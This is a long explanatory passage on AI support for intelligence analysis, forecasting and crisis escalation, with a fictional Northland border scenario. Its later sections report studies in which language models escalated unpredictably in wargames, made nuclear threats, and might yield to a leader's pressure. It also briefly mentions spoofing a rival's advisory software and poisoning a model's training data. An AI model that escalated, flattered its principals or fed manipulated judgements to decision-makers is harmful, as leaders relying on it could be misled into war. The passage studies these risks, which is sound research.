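Unlike a summary, a hypothesis has to explain the reports, often by connecting facts that no single report connects. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) tested whether five language models, including GPT-4, could form such hypotheses. They used three fictional terrorism cases from analyst training, with 41 to 111 reports each, and mixed in irrelevant reports.

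The researchers also built a memory aid called a dynamic evidence tree. The model condenses each new report into a short note, and a search finds earlier notes that may be related. The model discards the poor matches, attaches the new note to the right branch, and rewrites a short account of that line of investigation. The largest branch becomes the main story. The tree let the system process more reports than models of the time could read at once.

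The trees helped organise the evidence, especially in the largest case, but the models rarely inferred anything that the reports did not state. In one case, the reports pointed to a bomb on a ship, the *Holland Queen*. The models listed the people and places involved but never suggested that the ship might have a dangerous cargo. In a smaller test, a model tentatively linked two people because their names were similar, but it no longer did so when the researchers added two more people.

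These findings are a poor guide to current models. Yousuf and colleagues saw substantial improvement in early tests of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Repeating the experiment today would be difficult because the cases are widely used in training, so a newer model may have learned their solutions.

#### Does the tool frame the problem?

Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. She argues that the main danger is that a model influences how analysts see a problem before they reach any conclusion, and that better reasoning would not remove this danger. Each time they consult it, the model suggests the categories and the options. Many analysts using the same tool may then drift towards the most common interpretation, while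 dissenting views disappear. Junior analysts may also get less practice in arguing with their mentors, which is partly how they learn judgement.

The border example shows how this could happen. An analyst asks a model to sort the night's reports into signs of an exercise and signs of an attack. The model does this well and puts the blood report under "attack". But the two categories leave out pressure, even though the blood report earlier made pressure and attack equally likely, at 40% each. The analyst might check every citation and find no mistake.

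Pfaff's article presents no experiment, so it can't show how often seeing a model's hypotheses first narrows a team's thinking. A study could give half of its teams a model's hypotheses at the start and the other half the same hypotheses after they had written their own. If Pfaff is right, teams in the first half should consider fewer explanations and differ less from one another.

She also claims that AI cannot think, and notes that if you ask a language model, the answer is that it can't generate new knowledge. That is weak evidence, since a model's description of itself depends on its training. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) points out that models now solve important open problems in mathematics. Her argument about framing doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because a very capable colleague can influence how a team sees a problem more than a mediocre one can.

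However, a model could protect dissent. In 1973 a superior held back Lieutenant Siman-Tov's warning, and analysts today may fear losing their jobs if they dissent, but a model has no job to lose. At any hour, it can write the strongest arguments that Northland is and is not bluffing, and list the evidence that doesn't fit each one. Few teams have a colleague free to do that. But a manager can delete a model's objection even more easily than a lieutenant's, and a team can come to treat compulsory objections as a formality.

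The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Pfaff's argument is mostly against asking the model first. If analysts write down their own hypotheses, their estimates and what would change their minds, they can then use the model to challenge a position it didn't help to create. Pfaff herself recommends combining several models with human judgement, and wants agencies to require devil's advocacy.

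A challenger also has to hold its position. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) defines intelligence as reaching the right conclusion from data, and integrity as keeping that conclusion under pressure. Its tests use artificial data with known answers, so the researchers can measure both. The border team could try something similar by telling the model that the leader is sure Northland is bluffing. If the model then lowers its estimate of the chance of an attack without new evidence, it is not much use as a challenger.

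A good challenge should also give the team something to check. "If this were only an exercise, the blood would go back to the depots when it ends on Friday" gives the collectors a specific event to look for, whereas "Northland may have other motives" is too vague to help. The team can judge a testable objection against the evidence, however persuasive it sounds.

### Drafting and checking the assessment

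The CIA has begun to use models for writing as well as reading. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports a speech on 9 April 2026 in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The planned "coworkers" would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

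Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the agency wants these coworkers in all its analytic platforms within two years. The phrase "without human involvement" is Semafor's, and Ellis's reported remarks don't rule out that people chose the question, selected the sources or reviewed the result. The CIA has not released the report, so outsiders can't judge its quality.

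Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That promise is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgements, the sentences that state what the agency believes and how probable it is. In the border example, choosing between "unlikely" and "likely" is the most important thinking in the document. Having a model shorten the background section is much less risky.

A draft can also read well and still mislead. A model working from the team's notes might write, "Northland has moved blood supplies forward and issued new orders, consistent with preparation for an attack." But the blood report comes from a single source, the orders appear to be for training, and "consistent with" obscures that both also fit a pressure campaign. A better version would be, "One source reports that blood supplies are moving forward. If true, this makes an ordinary exercise less likely,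 but we still can't tell whether Northland means to attack Southland or to frighten it."

Software can check a draft against some standards much more easily than others. A simple program can flag a sentence that contains both a confidence level and a probability, or a probability word that is not on the official scale. A language model can also look for unsupported claims and missing alternatives, but someone has to decide whether the problems it flags are real. Neither can verify that the source of the blood report really had access to a depot.

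Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, written by a US Air Force intelligence staff, treats reliable checking of this kind as an open question. The staff point out that a model can fabricate sources and give different outputs for identical inputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved that way. The team can partly address the inconsistency by running the same request several times and looking closely at any judgement that changes. Agreement between runs does not corroborate a judgement, though, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

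Published research has mostly studied how well AI drafts intelligence reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work using public information, criticizes researchers for confusing drafting a report with producing verified intelligence. In one evaluation it covers, no model wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions about who was behind a cyberattack. In another project, the quality of a model's output improved when the model reviewed it for balance and factual consistency. But none of the papers in the survey tested whether people who received AI-assisted intelligence made better decisions.

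Newer trials with working analysts are at an early stage. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a pilot with four Brazilian air force image analysts. They answered ten questions about military doctrine, wrote a reconnaissance report with their usual tools, and rated how demanding the work was. The researchers left the comparison with AI help for a later study. The German experiment with 29 student soldiers therefore remains the best controlled evidence here, although its participants gave short answers to set questions instead of producing a finished assessment.

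### Giving probabilities

A model's forecasts are easier to test than its prose, because they can eventually be compared with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the border team gives a 40% chance of attack, it scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if Northland attacks and 0.4² = 0.16 if Northland doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

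A forecaster's Brier score is the average over many questions. Of the 100 imagined crises used earlier, ten end in attack. Blood supplies move forward in 15 of the 100, and six of those 15 end in attack.

| Forecasting method | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never predict an attack | 0% every time | 0.100 |
| Use only the base rate | 10% every time | 0.090 |
| Use the base rate and the blood supplies | 40% in 15 crises, 5% in 85 | 0.074 |

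The third forecaster is far more useful because she can tell the leader which crises are most dangerous, but her score is only 0.016 better than the second forecaster's. When attacks are rare, peaceful cases dominate the average, so a forecaster who never gives a warning can still get a score that looks respectable.

#### Language models and expert forecasters

Language models have improved quickly on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems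 were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information, gets forecasts from several models, and uses another model to combine their reasoning.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what this shows. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare these forecasts with those of models that answered different questions, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

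Comparing people and AI on the same current questions avoids the problem of the old human forecasts. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has ten professional forecasters and a selection of AI bots answer the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the latest season, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the best four individual forecasters were still human.

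The Metaculus results are also relevant to Pfaff's advice to use several models. In the summer season, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding weak forecasters made the combined forecast worse. A border team would do better with a few strong models that tend to make different mistakes.

#### Ordinary questions and rare crises

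These contests are good evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events about as well as experts. Metaculus, for example, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Whether Northland will attack within two weeks is a different kind of question, in ways that probably matter.

Many contest questions come with a market price, which combines the views of people who have studied the matter. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have done better on market questions by copying the price they were shown. A secret military plan may have no market. If there is one, most of its traders won't have seen the blood report, and Northland could place bets to move the price.

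Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a Metaculus forecasting competition that included a question on whether the United States would attack Iran. Humans took the first two places overall and an AI system came third. But the overall ranking is very little evidence of skill on that one war question. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a war that then breaks out, this raises their average Brier score over 100 questions by only about 0.009, which good forecasts of car sales and elections could easily offset.

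Even a record made up entirely of crises would take a long time to build. Suppose a system gives a 5% chance of attack in each of 20 similar crises when the true chance is 15%. People relying on its forecasts would expect about one attack, and there is still about an 18% chance that no more than one occurs. They could therefore go through all 20 crises without discovering that the system understated the risk by two-thirds.

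Researchers can add cases by testing models on past crises, but a model may have had access to the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many papers claiming to beat superforecasters use questions that had already been settled. Fictional crises avoid this problem, but they test whether a model can work out what the author intended, and a real adversary may think differently from the author.

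#### Statistical conflict forecasting

Governments and researchers also have older statistical systems built to forecast conflict. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues used four main factors, including the type of government and conflict in neighbouring countries, to forecast civil wars and similar breakdowns two years ahead. The model was more than 80% accurate. But if two countries in 100 were heading for a breakdown and the model correctly classified 80% of both the stable and the unstable countries, it would flag about 21 countries, fewer than two of them correctly.

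Recent violence is one of the best predictors of more violence, so statistical systems forecast best where fighting has already started. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), they used topics from more than four million newspaper articles to detect rising risk in these countries. ViEWS, a system run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in conflict up to three years ahead.

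These systems can help with strategic warning and supply a starting estimate that doesn't depend on last night's reports. They help much less with the border team's immediate question, because most of their data concerns conflict within countries, wars between states are rare, and a monthly forecast can't distinguish an exercise from an attack on Thursday.

#### Using a model's estimate in the border example

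Suppose a model using only public news gives a 15% chance of attack. The team could start from this estimate instead of the rough 10%. The blood report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 after allowing for the source's unreliability, which raises 15% to about 28%. But if the model had already used the blood report, applying the ratio would repeat the earlier mistake of counting one report twice. The team therefore needs a list of the model's sources before it can use the 15%.

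## How a crisis assessment can lead to escalation

Suppose the border team reports a 40% chance of attack, and its country's leader responds by sending bombers to Southland. Northland's analysts have to work out what the bombers are for, and their leader may act on what they conclude. So even an accurate assessment can help cause the war the team hoped to prevent.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A government can therefore escalate a crisis without realizing it, because its actions may seem significant only to the other side.

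### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line that matters to the other side. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) lists the usual motives: to gain an advantage, send a signal, learn how determined the opponent is, or avoid defeat. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a deliberate escalation.

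Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately but doesn't realise that the other side sees the action as an escalation. In October 1950, during the Korean War, American-led forces crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. Washington discounted China's warnings because it didn't think the advance threatened China. China's leaders thought it did, and sent in hundreds of thousands of troops.

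Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody in authority ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot. In November 2022 a stray Ukrainian missile hit a farm in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Some early reports said that a Russian missile had killed civilians in a NATO country. Poland and its allies checked where the missile had come from before they responded, and the war did not spread.

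Real crises can mix these types. A leader who orders a strike because of a false alarm escalates deliberately, but on a mistaken belief. A third party can also trigger escalation, for instance by disguising its own cyberattack as a rival's. A bad assessment is most dangerous in cases like these, because it can lead to escalation even if everyone after the analyst carries out their orders perfectly.

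### Kahn's ladder

In the 1960s, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from manoeuvring before a crisis to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. Thresholds separate groups of rungs and give leaders places to stop. The best-known threshold is between conventional and nuclear weapons.

The ladder is useful for listing options and asking what might follow each one. But leaders can skip rungs or climb down. A more serious problem is that the two sides may disagree about the rungs. The ally might see sending bombers to Southland as a low rung, well below firing a shot, while Northland might see bombers within range of its capital as the last step before a strike. Each government would then think the other had made the first major escalation.

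This also undermines escalation dominance, the position of a state that can make its opponent back down because going further would harm the opponent too much. Johnson explains that this position depends on where each side thinks it stands and what it expects to happen at the next level of escalation. If both sides believe they have escalation dominance, each will expect the other to back down.

Governments can sometimes agree during a crisis on where an act sits on the escalation ladder. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in retaliation for American strikes on its nuclear sites. A missile attack on a base would normally seem a serious escalation, but both governments treated this one as a way to de-escalate. Iran gave notice beforehand, and nobody died. President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice, and a ceasefire soon followed.

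### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how threats work that give opposite advice. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each arms or moves troops out of fear, and the other takes this as a sign of aggression and does the same. Firmness makes things worse because it confirms the other side's fears. The model is based on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure.

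The deterrence model assumes an aggressor who is looking for an easy gain. The aggressor takes restraint as weakness and tries for more, so the defender has to show early that an attack would fail or that its losses would outweigh its gains. Supporters of this model often cite Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he occupied most of the rest six months later. Supporters of the spiral model tend to cite the mobilisations of 1914.

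| The ally's response | If Northland is afraid | If Northland wants an easy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sends bombers to Southland | Northland's fears grow and it may strike first | Northland sees that an attack would be costly |
| Holds back | Northland calms down and the brigades go home | Northland concludes that nobody will defend Southland |

The leader can't tell from the team's 40% which column applies. Northland might be frightened and attack because it expects to be attacked, or ambitious and attack because it expects to win. Moving brigades and blood supplies is consistent with both. So the team has to assess why Northland might attack as well as how likely an attack is. It could ask whether the ally's recent actions give Northland any reason for fear, and whether Northland would accept foreign observers at its exercise. A frightened government has more reason than an ambitious one to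 accept them, particularly if Southland offers the same in return.

The leader may not have to choose a response that works only if Northland is an aggressor, or only if it is frightened. Jervis pointed out that the security dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Anti-tank missiles and mines would make an invasion harder without threatening Northland's capital. The ally could send those instead of bombers, and tell Northland privately that it will remove them when the brigades leave. This compromise can fail in either case, because an aggressor may see it as half-hearted and a frightened government may suspect that bombers will come next.

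### Drones over Poland, September 2025

Drones began crossing into Poland late on 9 September 2025 and kept coming for about seven hours. Polish and allied aircraft took off, and four airports closed. Allied forces shot down up to four drones, mostly with Dutch F-35 fighters. Until then, no NATO country had fired on Russian drones or aircraft in its own airspace since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

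The basic facts took months to settle. Poland told the UN Security Council three days later that 19 drones had entered its airspace, a presidential adviser soon confirmed 21, and prosecutors eventually counted more than 30. The recovered drones carried no explosives. At least some were Gerberas, cheap Russian drones often used as decoys, and some contained Polish SIM cards.

That night, Belarus warned Poland and Lithuania that electronic jamming had sent drones off course. It said it had brought some down itself. Russia's representative at the UN said that the drones used against Ukraine that night could not fly far enough to reach Poland. The Polish government said the incursion was deliberate, and Germany's defence minister agreed. Two analysts, including Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, told the BBC that the scale of the incursion made this almost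 certain. President Trump said it could have been a mistake.

The lack of explosives does little to show which reading is right. Russia sends decoys towards Ukraine to distract its air defences, so strays would often be unarmed, but a government that wanted to test NATO without killing anyone would also choose unarmed drones. The number of drones is more informative. One or two could easily drift, but an innocent explanation for more than 30 has to explain why drones kept going the same way for seven hours. Analysts can't count this as 30 independent mistakes, though, because a single jammer could divert many drones. Jamming does send drones into NATO countries, but the reported diversion of Ukrainian drones into Latvia in May 2026 involved only three.

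On balance, the evidence suggests the act was deliberate. There is much less evidence of its purpose, which could have been to test air defences, frighten the Polish public or see how the allies would react. Russia and Belarus were about to begin the main phase of their Zapad exercise, on 12 September, so Poland faced a problem like the border team's as well as the drones.

Poland and NATO chose a response that made sense under several interpretations of Russia's intentions. They destroyed drones over Polish territory but did not attack the launch sites. Poland restricted flights along its eastern border and invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, on consultation, rather than Article 5, on collective defence. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its air, sea and ground defences. These measures gave a frightened Russia little to fear while showing an ambitious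 one that NATO would shoot. Three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace a week after the operation began, so the response did not stop further incidents, but nobody knows what Russia would have done if NATO had held back or hit harder.

A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof that night, and Poland reported the damage to the Security Council as part of the incursion. It turned out that a missile from a Polish F-16 had missed a drone and landed on the house without exploding. If it had exploded and killed a family, Poland's leaders might have been choosing a response to deaths they wrongly blamed on Russia. A crisis team needs to know where its own side's missiles landed before it counts damage as evidence against the other side.

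### The argument from speed

The main argument that AI support makes crises more dangerous has four premises:

1. AI tools speed up assessment.
2. Faster assessment shortens deliberation.
3. Shorter deliberation lets more errors through.
4. Errors in a crisis can start a war.

Critics are not alone in accepting the first two. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, written at the US National Defense University, treats speed as an advantage and expects the time available for decisions to shrink. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that leaders who fear losing a fast war before they can think may adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack or letting lower commanders decide. Time pressure also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgement.

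AI tools speed up parts of a crisis assessment. Software can count vehicles or summarise 300 reports in minutes, but working out what Northland wants may take as long as before. The tools also produce more material to check. In a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

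**Does faster assessment shorten deliberation?** This premise is the weakest of the four, and simple arithmetic shows why:

time to deliberate = time until the leader must act − time to detect − time to assess

Faster detection and assessment leave more time to think if the deadline stays the same. Soviet planners in the 1980s feared having only eight minutes' warning of American missiles. If detecting and confirming a launch took five of those minutes, cutting this to two would double the leaders' time to decide, from three minutes to six. Horowitz notes that recognizing a launch faster could "buy back time", and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) concludes that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

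Checking an alarm quickly can help as much as early warning. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked like an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was soon open in front of him. It was a scientific rocket, and Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) includes the incident as a case study. Software that matched radar tracks with launch notices might have identified the rocket in seconds.

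The time that the tools save may not go to questioning the assessment. If software saves the border team eight hours, its leader could use them to question the assessment, or could ask for it eight hours earlier. Northland could also act faster, which would bring the deadline forward. Armies have shown interest in using the time to make more decisions; the US Army, for example, aims to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. A leader can resist this by setting the deadline first and reserving the saved hours for checking, but only if the other side's moves allow it.

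Shorter deliberation often lets more errors through, but extra time helps only if people use it to find new evidence or hear from someone who disagrees. In 1973, Israeli intelligence saw warning signs for days and explained each one away. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet warning centre, had only minutes to respond when a computer reported incoming American missiles. What he already knew made up for some of the time he lacked. He correctly reported a malfunction, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

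Errors can start a war, though the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 didn't, and neither did the missile at Przewodów. People checked, waited or doubted what they saw. This record offers limited reassurance because it is short and a nuclear war would have left few people to record it. The risk of war also depends on how many alarms occur. Suppose that five serious false alarms occur in a decade and each has a 1% chance of leading to war, for a total risk of about 5%. A new system that halved the danger of each alarm but tripled their number would raise the total to about 7%.

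Horowitz says there is no empirical evidence to settle the wider dispute about AI and nuclear stability. But he predicts that states confident of being able to retaliate after a nuclear strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI than states that fear losing their weapons in a first strike. By the same logic, if Southland can survive the first day of an invasion, its ally can wait for another satellite pass.

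Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, know of no AI decision-support system that governments use directly in deciding whether to go to war. But AI already influences these decisions indirectly through intelligence work, as Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, “war”*. Its use there can change what leaders hear and how soon they hear it.

### Could AI encourage restraint?

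The international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think that AI could help leaders avoid a spiral. Their summary appears in Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and recognising that their own actions may have helped cause that fear. AI might support this by finding patterns in past and current behaviour that analysts overlook. Wheeler and Holmes illustrate this with thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer.

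The border team could try this in an hour by giving a language model a dated list of everything the ally has done near Northland in the past month, without the ally's explanations, and asking for the assessment that Northland's own analysts might write. The assessment might show that a routine tanker flight and an unannounced air defence drill fell on the same day, two days before the brigades moved. The team could then check whether Northland's alert level rose that day. If it did, fear becomes a more plausible motive for moving the brigades, and the leader can explain the flight and the drill to Northland.

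A common objection is that AI can't feel fear or trust. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports that Holmes and Wheeler accept this limit and want AI to complement human judgement. The limit matters less in the exercise above, where a model can point out that Northland might be afraid of bombers without feeling fear itself, than when leaders have to reach a deal. In 1962 Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to help settle the crisis over Cuba. Software might have suggested the trade, but Khrushchev had to believe that Kennedy would keep his word.

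A more serious problem is that a sympathetic account of Northland can be convincing but wrong. An aggressor has good reason to appear frightened, and may have spent months publishing complaints that a model will repeat. The team should therefore ask for a second assessment that assumes Northland's leader wants an easy gain, then look for evidence that favours one assessment over the other. The historical record may also bias a model towards escalation, because scholars write far more about wars than about crises that ended peacefully.

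There is little evidence so far that leaders make better decisions after reading an AI-written account of the opponent's fears. Wheeler and Holmes offer thought experiments, not trials with real teams. Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 wargame study in which AI systems understood human deterrence signals poorly and made escalation more likely, although the study predates today's language models. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that newer models also readily made nuclear threats in simulated crises. None of these studies tested whether such an account improves leaders' decisions, so that still needs testing.

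### When each side suspects the other of using AI

Northland's leader may wonder whether a person or software prompted the ally's latest move. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2023 exercise that tried to test the effects of such uncertainty. In it, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, giving one an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and telling the other that these were unknown. Both groups otherwise faced the same crisis, in which the rival followed a script and escalated in each of three rounds.

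The groups did not differ significantly on five of the six comparisons that CSIS tested, including their mix of diplomatic, military and other measures and their estimates of nuclear risk. The exception came in the last round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who didn't know about the rival's AI hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. Some argued that they had to escalate to end the fighting.

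CSIS takes the similarities as evidence against the idea that AI sets off a security dilemma. That conclusion is too strong, because a game with 29 players could easily miss a real effect. The one difference is also weak evidence. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The players also talked within their groups, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers.

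The players' discussions are more useful than the statistics. They wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to watch the rival, but worried that its AI-supported warning systems would flag this as preparation for an attack. Some discussed ways to "spoof and confuse" the software that advised the rival's leaders. Others saw a danger in cutting the rival's communications, because its models would then produce worse advice from old data. Cutting communications to gain a military advantage may therefore lead the rival to assume the worst.

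An adversary can manipulate a system's inputs mainly by poisoning the data a model learns from, so that the model later overlooks a certain kind of vehicle, or by feeding false information to a finished system, as decoys do. In Erskine's report, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks also warns that two states' AI systems could interact in ways that neither state intended. In the border example, Northland's software might raise its alert level because the ally's surveillance flights had increased, and the ally's software might order more flights because of the alert.

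Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody has attempted any. Suppose that Northland's analysts see a 40% chance that the ally will attack. A satellite image then shows the ally's bombers going home. The analysts think such an image is 80% likely if no attack is coming and 20% likely if one is, so their estimate should fall to 14%. But suppose they also think there is an even chance that someone planted the image, and that a planted image would appear whatever the ally intended. Their estimate then falls only to 31%, even though the image is genuine and the ally has made a real concession.

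Governments could reduce some of this suspicion by talking about it. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one that American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. Deeks adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so blaming the software might not calm them. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, but Kritski and Almeida (2026) note in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that AI capabilities change quickly and are hard to measure. The border team's leader can't wait for a treaty, but if the ally withdraws its bombers, the ally could tell Northland when they will leave and invite Northland's military attaché to watch.

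## What AI wargames can tell a crisis team

Before the ally sends bombers to Southland or withdraws them, the border team can try the move in a wargame and see how someone playing Northland reacts. Armies have rehearsed this way with human players for about two hundred years. Language models can now play every part, and software can run hundreds of short games within the team's 36 hours. The experiments so far give the leader little reason to treat how often Northland attacks in these games as a forecast, but they support a more modest use of the games.

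### What a wargame is for

A wargame is useful mainly because it reveals options and reactions that the planners overlooked. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent who wants to win will think of some of them. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which the American side couldn't intercept, and his surprise attack with missiles and small boats sank 16 of its warships in the simulation. The organisers then refloated the ships and limited what he could do.

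Van Riper's attack showed that the fleet was vulnerable to such an attack, but not how likely a real enemy was to try one. Some games do aim to measure things. League and Dawson (2026) explain in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that these analytic wargames resemble experiments, in which the designers control the variables and play often enough to test a hypothesis. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed fell short of that standard. The border team needs an exploratory game, because it wants to know what it has missed.

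The players' reasons can be more useful than their moves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) draws on wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who thinks games often fail because the organisers keep a record of the players' decisions but not of their reasoning. If the person playing Northland attacks on the third day, the team should write down why, because an attack made for fear that bombers were about to strike calls for a different remedy from one made in the belief that nobody would stop it.

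### The jobs AI can do in a wargame

A language model can play someone on the team's own side, such as Southland's prime minister, or the opponent, Northland. It can umpire by deciding what each move achieves, and it can take notes and draft the lessons. It can also write variants of the scenario, such as one in which the exercise ends early or one in which a Southland patrol opens fire.

Mistakes do more damage in some of these jobs than in others. People can check notes against the record, and a silly variant wastes only a few minutes. But when a model plays the opponent or umpire, everyone else in the game reacts to its mistakes. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that models in these roles determine what an actor attempts and what then becomes "simulated reality".

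Downes-Martin calls the umpire the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. In the 1820s, umpires in the Prussian game *Kriegsspiel* used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow, but this introduced their biases. Both methods are still used, as is a compromise in which the umpire may adjust the results the rules produce.

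Epstein used 378 player actions from nine games to test how much an AI umpire's choice of target number matters. A player states the odds that an action will work, the umpire turns them into a target number, and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die rolls that number or higher. Suppose Northland's player gives a brigade a 60% chance of crossing a river. The umpire agrees and sets the target at 9, so a roll of 10 gets the brigade across. If the same umpire judges the crossing again and sets the target at 12, a roll of 10 fails.

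When an AI judged the same actions again with the dice rolls fixed, 3–6% of outcomes changed if it could only adjust the rulebook's target, compared with 14–16% if it set the target itself. If a game has 20 rulings, each with an independent 15% chance of changing, at least one will change in 96% of repeats, and a single ruling can send a game down a different path. Totals can hide changes to individual rulings. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only eight. Consistent rulings can also be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which were right. But a border team that uses an AI umpire should at least give it fixed rules and keep a record of its reasons.

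### The first experiments with AI players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment to which many later studies respond. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries. Every simulated day for two weeks, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a language model then described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

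*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were nevertheless more common than escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), it was the only model tested that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

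Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the original paper's more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change with the scenario. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 are now several generations old, so these early results are weak evidence of how a current model would play, but they did raise the question of whether escalation comes from the models or from the games.

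### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. A turn had four steps:

1. Reflect: the model assesses the situation, the opponent's honesty and the quality of its own judgement.
2. Forecast: it predicts the opponent's next action and states its confidence.
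3. Signal: it publicly declares what it intends to do.
4. Act: it privately chooses what it will really do, and explains how this fits its forecast.

Both players went through these steps at the same time, and neither saw the other's choice until the turn ended. They chose from 30 options based on Kahn's escalation ladder. The game described the options in words and did not number them.

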